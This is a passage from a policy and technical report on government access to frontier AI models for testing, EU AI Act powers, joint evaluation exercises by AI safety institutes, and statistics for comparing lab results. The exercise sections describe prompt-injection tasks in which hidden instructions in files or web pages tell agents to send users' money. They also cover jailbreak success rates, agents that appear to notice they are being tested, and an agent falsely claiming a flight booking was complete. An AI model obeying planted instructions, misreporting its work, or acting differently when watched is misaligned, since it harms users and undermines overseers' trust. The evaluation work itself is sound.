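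The first American intervention, Lutnick's letter in June, was an order. The second, in September, was a White House request, which Anthropic appears to have followed. After June the company had good reason to expect that refusing would harm it, so the difference may have mattered less in practice than in law. It did matter to Britain, which had no published decision to challenge and had to rely on a minister's lobbying.

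### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91, the Commission may require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the technical documents the Act obliges them to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and set a deadline. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which in practice lets the two sides try to settle the matter informally.

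Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access may face the fines described earlier.

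Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with their duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has therefore had only four months to use Articles 91 and 92, and nobody yet knows how a court would treat a disputed request for source code.

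The main weakness is the timing of access. The Act attaches a provider's duties to placing a model on the EU market, so the Commission's clearest right to test begins around the time of release, too late for a pre-release test. The Commission may know about the model earlier, because a provider must notify it within two weeks once a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once it becomes clear that the model will, but the notification does not include a copy of the model. The Act also largely excludes models that a company uses only internally.

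Anthropic's two products show how EU and American law could conflict. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, which suggests that it was not on the EU market. But Fable 5.1 is the same model, offered for general use, and Article 92 of the EU AI Act applies to models rather than particular configurations of them. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the AI Office could argue that it may examine the underlying model with the safeguards loosened. If the Commission demanded that access and an American export order forbade it, Anthropic would have to break EU or American law, or take the model off the European market.

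The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts completed in July 2025, partly fills the gap before release. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to appoint qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

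After releasing a model, signatories to the code must also give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, including that version's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code mentions 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1. Meta refused to sign the code. Developers pick the evaluators, so AISI could be one of them but could not insist on it.

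| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Contract with the developer | Agreements with developers and a voluntary framework | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92; voluntary Code of Practice |
| Access before release | Yes, if the developer agrees | Yes, for up to 30 days under the framework | No clear right for the Commission; outside evaluators under the code |
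| If the developer refuses | No sanction | No sanction under the framework, but the government has used export controls | The Commission can fine the provider |
| Main weakness | The developer or the US government can end access | Unpublished rules | Access may come too late to change the release |

Powers like the EU's would not have solved Britain's problem in September, because AISI wanted the models before their release and a British copy of Article 92 would have applied afterwards. A law requiring testing before a model went on sale in Britain would have come closer to solving it, but a developer under American pressure could have responded by not selling there. Britain would be taking a larger risk with such a law than the EU would, because its market is much smaller.

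### Who may see the findings

A tester's contract with the developer usually determines who else may learn the results. Suppose AISI finds a series of prompts that makes the Californian model write working attack software. The developer will want AISI to keep the prompts secret until the fault is fixed, and everyone else should want that too. AISI could still tell a foreign partner that the fault exists and how serious it is, if the contract allows it. The simplest solution is to name the partner institutes in the contract from the start and set separate rules for sharing prompts, scores and overall conclusions.

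AISI must also guard against public requests for the information it receives, because it is part of a government department and therefore subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The Act has exemptions for trade secrets, information supplied in confidence, national security and international relations. These cover most of what a developer would worry about, but several require officials to weigh the public interest in each case, and a cautious company may want to know in advance how AISI would do that.

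Classified findings are harder to share. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the American benchmark that sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified. An ally without access to the benchmark could learn that a model had met the threshold but not what the threshold was. Even a country that receives the figures usually needs permission to pass them on from the country that classified them. If the NSA gave British officials a result through intelligence channels, they could not simply forward it to the AI Office.

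Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and classified information. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. An exception allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

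### Whether AISI qualifies under Article 78

On an ordinary reading, AISI is not a "regulatory authority", because it neither makes nor enforces rules. A court might accept a wider reading, since the Act does not define the term, AISI belongs to a government department, departments do regulate, and Article 78 is meant to help authorities that deal with the same risks. But EU courts generally interpret exceptions narrowly, and this one removes a protection that developers were promised in return for handing over their secrets. A company that objected to the transfer would have a credible case, so the Commission would be unwise to send AISI a confidential report based only on the wider reading.

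Britain could name an existing regulator as the recipient, such as Ofcom, which enforces the country's online safety law. That would satisfy the wording, but Ofcom does not test frontier models for their ability to attack networks or help make weapons, and it would need the EU's agreement to pass the report to the people who do. Parliament could instead make AISI a regulator, but developers would then have the same reason to be guarded with AISI as with the AI Office, and Britain would lose some of the openness from developers that makes AISI worth sharing information with.

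The Commission could also appoint AISI specialists as independent experts under Article 92. The Act requires these experts to have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. AISI's staff could probably meet both conditions, although the Commission might hesitate to give employees of a foreign government access to source code. They would see the evidence while working for the Commission, but Article 78 would stop them from sharing it with AISI. The arrangement would therefore help the AI Office, which is short of testers, more than it would help AISI.

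The developer's consent avoids most of these difficulties. If the Californian company agreed before testing that AISI and the AI Office may both see a specified report, neither body would need to rely on the exception for foreign regulators. Its lawyers would probably ask the Commission not to use the report in a case against the company, but a regulator can hardly promise not to use evidence of a breach. The lawyers might accept a narrower agreement, in which the two bodies share test designs, scores and warnings of serious danger while internal documents stay with whichever body obtained them. The two bodies don't need such an agreement to exchange test designs that contain no confidential information, so they can do that now.

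## Joint testing exercises and their results

Most joint testing so far has involved nothing confidential. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network's members published three joint testing exercises, mostly on models that anyone can download, so the testers needed little from developers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, still counted only three in November 2026. By then, Singapore and South Korea had published a smaller exercise. In late 2024, Britain and the United States also jointly tested two models before their release.

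The Network's members mainly wanted to learn how to test. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the third exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks | Runs | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark | Three public benchmarks | Not reported | Automatic scoring |
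| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | 1 | One model, then people |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | UK | Mistral Large | English, Japanese, Korean | 40 tasks and 13,000 prompts | 10 | Automatic scoring; members read transcripts |
| Leakage and fraud by agents, July 2025 | Singapore | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 per language | 1 | Two models, and people |
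| Cybersecurity agents, July 2025 | UK | Two, unnamed | Not varied | 119 | 10 | Automatic scoring; members read transcripts |
| Data leakage by agents, June 2026 | Singapore, South Korea | Three, unnamed | Not varied | 12 scenarios | 10 at each institute | One model; people checked a tenth |

### The pilot: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the Network's first meeting in San Francisco. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and three public benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The members knew the first two were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model, but this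 did not matter because the pilot was a rehearsal.

The three institutes should have got nearly the same score on GSM8K, because all of them showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples, yet Singapore measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings: the limit on the length of the model's answer, and the parser, which is the code that picks the final number out of the model's reasoning. If the limit cuts the model off too early, or the parser picks the wrong number, a correct solution counts as a mistake. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for AISI.

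The institutes ran the tests with AISI's Inspect and with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that Singapore's institute also used for the later exercises. The teams did not blame the software for the gap. Testers can choose the same length limit or different ones, whichever program they use.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the testers prompted the model differently, not because anyone had made an error. Scores are out of 100 and combine how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. AISI gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans spent longer on the wording, gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7. AISI's figure shows roughly how the model performs when asked simply, while the American figure is closer to its best performance.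 A government worried about misuse would usually want the American figure, since an attacker will also take trouble over the wording.

Only the Americans ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, and this became the subject of the next exercise.

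### Two models before release

The UK and US AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' skills, including biology, cyberattack and software development. The two institutes published joint reports in November and December 2024.

Both models were on sale by the time the reports appeared. Neither company is known to have delayed or changed its launch because of the findings, though outsiders might not hear about a small fix.

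The British and American institutes do not appear to have published another joint report on an unreleased model. Both continued to test new models, but in parallel, under their own arrangements with developers. System cards seldom include enough detail to compare the two sets of results.

### Ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold when the user writes in a language other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the full account. The members translated up to 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked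 each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language marked it again.

Human evaluators rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The members did not disclose which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but all languages were within about 10 to 15 points of it. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that 63.7% of these attacks succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

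The automated judge's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The judge often wrongly accepted answers because they included a warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of that advice, but the human grader rejected it because the rest was a guide to doing the test.

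Japan's figures show why an overall rate of disagreement can mislead. In one set of 800 answers, human graders found 111 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 59 of those. It rejected none that the graders accepted. The judge and the graders therefore disagreed on only 7% of all answers, even though the judge missed more than half of the unacceptable ones. The Japanese graders could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have brought their marks closer to those verdicts.

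Translation also caused problems. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. In a prompt that told the model to translate the English word "Hello", the word was changed to "Helo", and the model refused because it did not recognise it. Canada's Cantonese grader pointed out that the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so a prompt about copying it tested nothing there. The Cantonese test was also much shorter than most and left out the jailbreaks, so its results cannot be compared with the Japanese ones.

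Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough to run everything else only once. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the answers. All the answers in the other languages came from a single laboratory.

AISI led a separate strand on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the material. This time the members agreed on prompts and settings beforehand and all used Inspect to read the transcripts, which avoided the repair work the pilot had needed. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary by the International Network of AI Safety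 Institutes, gives no success rates and warns against reading the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release.

### How the agent exercise ran, step by step

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are harder to test because they take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

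The members began by collecting tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten more on phishing and impersonation. In some tasks the user asks for something criminal. In others the request is innocent, but a file or web page the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest are innocent requests that could cause harm if the agent carried them out as written. For example, the user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password.

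Some of the tasks came from tests for chatbots, and the members had to rewrite them from "write instructions to do this" to "do this". The agent needed tools for these tasks, so the members wrote imitation ones that returned plausible replies without accessing a real account. They ended up with 156 tasks and 132 tools for each language.

The tasks were then translated into eight languages, which was harder than in February because the tools are computer code. If a translator changes a customer's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent looks for someone who does not exist. The members decided to follow local programming habits, so the Farsi version kept tool names in English. They also adapted some content. For example, the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa, a mobile payment service mentioned in Kenya's tasks, with Airtel Money.

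Singapore ran all the tasks once on Moonshot with two agents, a large closed model (A) and a smaller open one (B). That produced about 2,800 records, each showing the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its final reply. Two other models judged the records. Human graders also marked them, using sheets that no longer showed the judges' verdicts because of a lesson learned in February. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marks for English.

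The graders did not always agree on what counted as harm, so reconciling their marks took discussion. One question was whether an agent could safely send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Another was how to mark an agent that starts on a crime and then stops to ask a question. People generally marked that as a failure, while some of the judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. The members refined their definitions as they went and used the human marks for the published pass rates. Even so, the country chapters differ slightly. Canada's gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's gives 60%.

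### What the agents did

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% across languages, and Model B passed 23%. An agent failed a task if it caused harm, refused an innocent request or could not work the tools. In English, roughly 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. A low pass rate therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent is dangerous. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret.

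A model can also appear safe because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. Model B did better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information, but Canada's graders found that the models were often too weak in Farsi to carry out the hidden instructions. The graders expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

The judges did worse than in February. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the average disagreement with human graders at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. Errors of that size are larger than many of the differences the exercise was meant to detect, such as Model A's gap of about ten points between English and Farsi.

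In a few cases the agents seemed to realise that the situation was artificial. One invented a false identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The members attributed most, but not all, of this to unrealistic tools. An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse in real use than it did in the test.

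South Korea ran Model A at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception that it could not explain. France rewrote the instructions for the judge because the original ones required it to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

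### The cybersecurity strand

AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the other half of the exercise, using Inspect. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part as a contribution of technical expertise. It was the office's first documented role in running the tests. The three institutes gave two open models, E and F, the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. In each challenge the agent has to find a hidden string of text, so grading is simple. The agents had ten attempts at every task, and the institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

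Most of the changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. It hardly helped to double the agents' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran it through another tool. The success rate fell only slightly, but on Intercode Model F used 120 times as many tokens as before, which the score alone would not have shown.

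Model E solved fewer tasks at high temperatures, while Model F was barely affected, probably because other settings already limited how random its output could be. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, attributing the decline to Model F, and AISI's summary repeats the mistake. Anyone who followed the summary's advice would adjust the wrong model.

Faults in the test environment caused many of the agents' failures. A search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of these faults, such as a missing file or no internet connection, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused one agent to fail four of its ten attempts. Stronger agents would probably have worked around most of these faults, but the scores may still understate what the two models could do. Errors in a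 shared test, such as the wrong file name, can also affect everyone who uses it.

### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

In the Network's larger exercises, most tasks ran on one institute's system. In 2026, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea instead each built their own version of a test, after agreeing on twelve office and customer service scenarios, the three models to test and the marking criteria. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report the results in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

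In these scenarios, the agent must do ordinary work without giving away information, and nobody attacks it. In one, it must send meeting notes to everyone who attended but leave out a remark about suing the other company. Each institute ran each scenario ten times with each model. A fourth model marked every run against a list of yes-or-no questions, and people checked a tenth of the records.

No model was both fully correct and fully safe throughout. Agents sometimes described things they had not done. One agent booking a flight said it could see a payment confirmation message that never appeared on the page. It then put two flights in the user's calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

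On Singapore's six scenarios, the two institutes got nearly the same safety result for Model B, which was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of South Korea's. But they differed on how often it was both safe and fully correct, with 35 such runs in Singapore and only 21 in South Korea. On the six Korean scenarios, the institutes even disagreed about which model did the work best. Model B came first in Singapore's version and Model A in South Korea's.

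Several things could explain this. South Korea's version ran on Inspect and Singapore's on its own software. The agent reached the simulated customer in different ways, and South Korea used some live services where Singapore used imitations. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean scenarios because they hit its length limit, which may have raised its scores, while South Korea had no such runs. The institutes wanted these differences because real companies will set up their agents differently, but this makes it impossible to tell which difference changed the scores. Both institutes used the same model as judge, so their agreement on safety is a little less independent than it looks.

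### What the exercises establish

The firmest result is that competent teams who test the same model on the same questions can get scores that differ by five to ten points because of settings not reported with the published scores. The pilot found this in tests of simple arithmetic, where the cause was easy to trace. Singapore and South Korea found something similar in tests of agents, though the cause was harder to trace. The Network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, has since issued guidance on automated testing in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

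There is also good evidence that a model cannot yet replace human graders, particularly in languages with little training data. The same weakness appeared in two exercises that used different models and tasks. But the human grades are not fully reliable either. Most languages had very few graders in February, South Korea's graders gave different marks when they graded the same answer again, and Canada's observations on Farsi came from one person.

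The exercises provide much less evidence about how safe any model is. The participants acknowledge that they tested only a handful of models, mostly in a single run, using uneven translations and public benchmarks that do not cover every risk. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, chance could move the result by about eight percentage points either way. The cybersecurity strand repeated each task ten times, but its margins of error were still wide. The models are also dated, as today's agents can work on a software task for far longer than those of 2025. The cybersecurity team warned that more capable agents might make better use of a larger token budget.

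Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of all ten members and found that Singapore and Britain led and ran tests in every exercise. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote new tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The United States helped lead the pilot, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise and was absent from the third, although the testers used a version of Cybench that the American centre had built. The published record may be incomplete, and Canada may have been content to concentrate on languages. Still, most of the languages had only one run, in Singapore, which several countries helped to mark, so a report that lists nine participants does not provide nine independent confirmations.

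None of the published accounts mentions a release that a developer delayed, or a decision that a regulator took, because of a joint exercise. This is unsurprising. The Network's exercises mostly used models already in circulation. The pilot published scores for a named model, but only on arithmetic, reading and general knowledge, which indicate little about risk. The later reports either conceal which model got which score or give no scores, so a clinic or a ministry could not use them to choose between models. The AI Office knew more than the public because it ran some of the tests itself, but in July 2025 its enforcement powers were still a year away.

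## How laboratories make their test results comparable

Suppose AISI and Japan's institute both test the Californian model on network intrusion. AISI reports that the model completed 62% of the tasks, and Japan's institute reports 54%. Whether the two institutes disagree depends on how closely their tests matched and how far chance could have moved each figure. Published results rarely include enough detail to judge either.

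In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public test results from 30 organisations. The records for 96.5% of these results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the answer length limit. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but nobody can tell which ones without the missing settings.

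### What has to match

Laboratories need more than a model's name to know that they are testing the same system. Several cloud companies may offer the same model but run it differently, for example by compressing its weights to save money or accepting shorter inputs, and NAAIMES warns that its capabilities can then differ materially. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database in which 98% of results do not identify the platform that ran the model. The safeguards must also match, because a version that refuses fewer requests will complete more intrusions.

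Prompts and testing software can matter even more. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7 on a test of general knowledge when it was run with one program and 48.8 when it was run with another. Testers can also follow the same instructions and still not run the same test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen published benchmarks and compared the results answer by answer with the official ones. On one benchmark, the rerun drew different questions because a data-processing program had reordered the rows. On another, one model's official answers were all empty and scored zero, but in the rerun the model wrote something and earned a few points.

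Testers of agents must also use the same tools, token budget and scaffold, which is the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps. None of the agent results that Reuel and colleagues collected included the limits the testers had set. But even a shared scaffold can suit one model better than another. In results that Batzner and colleagues compared, changing the scaffold substantially raised one Claude model's accuracy and lowered another's.

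A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, a tester who allows ten attempts and counts any success will record a success 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), compared with 30% for a tester who allows only one. Both methods are legitimate. Ten attempts are suitable for assessing the risk from an attacker who can retry without being noticed, and one is suitable for a clinic that needs the right answer immediately.

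Graders also add variation. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it marked them again, even at a temperature of zero. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that when a model regraded a full set of answers to medical questions, individual verdicts changed but the overall results did not change significantly. Both findings can be true because errors in both directions tend to cancel out over many answers. However, the judges in the Network's exercises were usually too lenient, and a larger test does not cancel errors that always go in the same direction. Two institutes therefore need to use the same grader and to know how its verdicts compare with those of human graders.

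### The principles agreed in San Diego

The Network's members agreed on eight principles in San Diego in December 2025, and AISI published them in February 2026. Four of them cover what testers should write down. Testers should decide what they are testing for before building or running anything. They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow.

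The other half are about the test itself. Testers should check its quality, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short. They should estimate uncertainty, make the set-up realistic, and consider how the model behaves in different languages and cultures. They should also decide whether to measure the model's best performance or what an ordinary user would get. That choice alone could explain the gap in the example, just as different prompting explained the gap in reading scores in the 2024 pilot.

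The eight principles set no numerical values, so two institutes could follow all of them and still choose different token budgets, graders and numbers of attempts. Readers could see these differences in the institutes' reports, which is an improvement on most published results, but the scores would be no easier to compare.

The members also left open whether testers should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They did not settle what testers should do first when they lack the resources to do everything, what to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test whole systems.

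Individual institutes have since published answers to some of these questions. France's institute advises testers to work out which decision the test will inform, start with light tests, and go further only if those find something. Canada's institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, that evaluators should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to AISI, it makes an exception for dangerous material, such as cyberattack datasets and details of jailbreaks. The exception is reasonable, but it applies to the tests where governments most need a second opinion. AISI could give the intrusion tasks to Japan's institute in confidence, but a university that wanted to check both institutes' results would not get the tasks.

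### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's first guidance document covers only automated tests of what a model can do, in which software or another model grades the answers. It is for testers who use existing tests. NAAIMES left out agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The intrusion test in the example needs an agent, so the guidance does not cover it, although NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agents.

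Testers should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. AISI should keep the prompt fixed if it wants to compare how two models respond to that prompt, but tune the prompt for each model if it wants to measure what each is capable of, because a model's results on a prompt that suits it poorly reveal little about its ability.

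Tuning risks fitting the prompt to the test questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets, with two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. This is good scientific practice, but it requires many tasks. An institute with 200 tasks would have only 40 to 60 left for its published score, and to keep 200 it might need 800 or more. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a tester with a very large set can tune on a smaller share. Two institutes that plan to compare results should also agree on the division beforehand, or one may report a score on tasks that the other used for experiments or tuning.

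| What has to match | What NAAIMES asks testers to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Record the version, the provider and whether safeguards were on | How to detect a change the provider has not disclosed |
| Prompts | Fix or tune them according to the purpose, and document each change | When to stop tuning |
| Tools and token budget | Consult other guidance, including NIST's and METR's | Common rules for agents, which the Network plans to address next |
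| Attempts | Run several per task, and state how they were combined | How many |
| Grader | Use the same one throughout, and check it against people on a sample | How much disagreement with people is acceptable |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | When a difference between two institutes matters |

Testers should begin with small runs and compare the results with the developer's own scores, since a large gap may mean that they have a faulty copy of the model. But if they look for mistakes only when the scores differ, they will correct those mistakes and miss others, and over time their supposedly independent results will move closer to the developer's. Testers can reduce this risk by also inspecting some of the runs that matched.

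NAAIMES also asks testers to keep full logs of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts, and the exact version of the code. This may be the most useful item in the guidance, because it lets a second institute later trace the cause of a difference in results, as the teams in the 2024 pilot did.

NAAIMES acknowledges two gaps in its guidance that affect small institutes most. The guidance does not say which steps a tester should drop when money runs out, or whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice. It is also voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan for similar work with developers, the UK AI Security Institute hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards but does not seek to mandate it.

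### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories in other fields distinguish between two kinds of consistency. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories carry out the test. Statisticians measure the spread of results as a variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the variances add up:

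reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

Eight laboratories used this method to assess a chemical analysis in a study summarised in *Sample records for interlaboratory validation study*. For an AI test, suppose that repeated runs at one institute have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that differences between institutes add a standard deviation of 4. The standard deviation across institutes is then 5 points (√(3² + 4²)). AISI could almost eliminate the variation between runs by averaging a hundred of them, but the variation between institutes would remain, because every run would use AISI's prompts and grader.

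Some AI tests have poor repeatability. *Beyond Leaderboards* describes a benchmark on which researchers reran identical comparisons between two set-ups. The measured gap between the set-ups varied by a median of 14.4 percentage points, and by 32.7 in the worst case. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate this variation, partly because providers process requests in batches, which can alter the output. An institute should therefore repeat its own test before blaming a partner for a different result.

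### When two results agree

Many laboratories check one another through proficiency tests. VSL's *Why Proficiency Testing Is Essential in a Data-Driven World* explains that the organiser sends every laboratory the same sample or circulates a single instrument among them. Each laboratory measures it in its usual way, and the organiser compares the results anonymously. In a 2026 round run by INTA, Spain's aerospace research institute, the laboratories take turns measuring an electronic calibrator worth about €10,000. An open AI model would be easier to share, since every institute can download an identical copy.

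The organiser can then calculate a score, usually written En and here shortened to E:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, each equal to twice the standard error. The standard error is the typical distance between a result and its long-run average. The results count as agreeing if E is between −1 and 1. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* explains that the uncertainties in the formula correspond to a confidence level of about 95%, so two equivalent laboratories would fail about one comparison in twenty. If all ten members of the Network compared results in pairs, they would make 45 comparisons and should expect about two to fail even if the laboratories were equivalent.

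For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose each institute used 200 tasks of the same kind, with no tasks in common. AISI's 62% then has a standard error of 3.4 points and an expanded uncertainty of 6.9, while the figures for Japan's 54% are 3.5 and 7.0. The denominator is 9.8 points, so E is 8/9.8, or about 0.81, and the two results agree.

If each institute runs 2,000 tasks, both expanded uncertainties fall to about 2.2 points and the denominator of the formula falls to 3.1. E is then about 2.6, so the results count as disagreeing, even though neither score has changed. The change from agreement to disagreement happens at about 300 tasks each.

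Agreement at 200 tasks is therefore weak evidence, because the test was too small to distinguish a real gap of eight points from chance. With only 50 tasks each, the institutes would have passed by a wider margin, with an E of about 0.4, because the formula makes it easier to pass when results are less precise. Governments that want to rely on agreement should set a maximum uncertainty before the test, based on the smallest difference that would change their decision.

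Disagreement at 2,000 tasks also needs careful interpretation, because the standard errors cover only chance variation in which tasks came up and how the model performed on them. They leave out the effect of each institute's prompts, tools and grader. If each institute added a standard uncertainty of 3 points for its set-up, E would fall from 2.6 to about 0.9, and their results would agree again. Including set-up effects would represent the uncertainty better, but the Network has run too few comparisons to know whether 3 points is the right figure.

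An institute that runs 200 tasks ten times each has 2,000 records, but its evidence still comes from 200 tasks. If it enters 2,000 in the formula as the number of tasks, it will understate its uncertainty and may report a disagreement that does not exist.

In an ordinary proficiency test, x₂ is often a reference value that the organiser has established independently, so E shows whether a laboratory's result is correct. Nobody has such a value for the Californian model's skill at intrusion, so E can show only whether two institutes' results are consistent.

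### Why shared tasks need a paired comparison

The formula also assumes that chance affects the two results separately. If both institutes use the same 200 tasks, it does not, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores together. The formula then counts the luck of the draw as a possible cause of the gap, which it cannot be. The institutes should instead compare their results task by task. Suppose each made one attempt at every task, with these results:

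| | Japan's institute: success | Japan's institute: failure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: success | 104 | 20 |
| AISI: failure | 4 | 72 |

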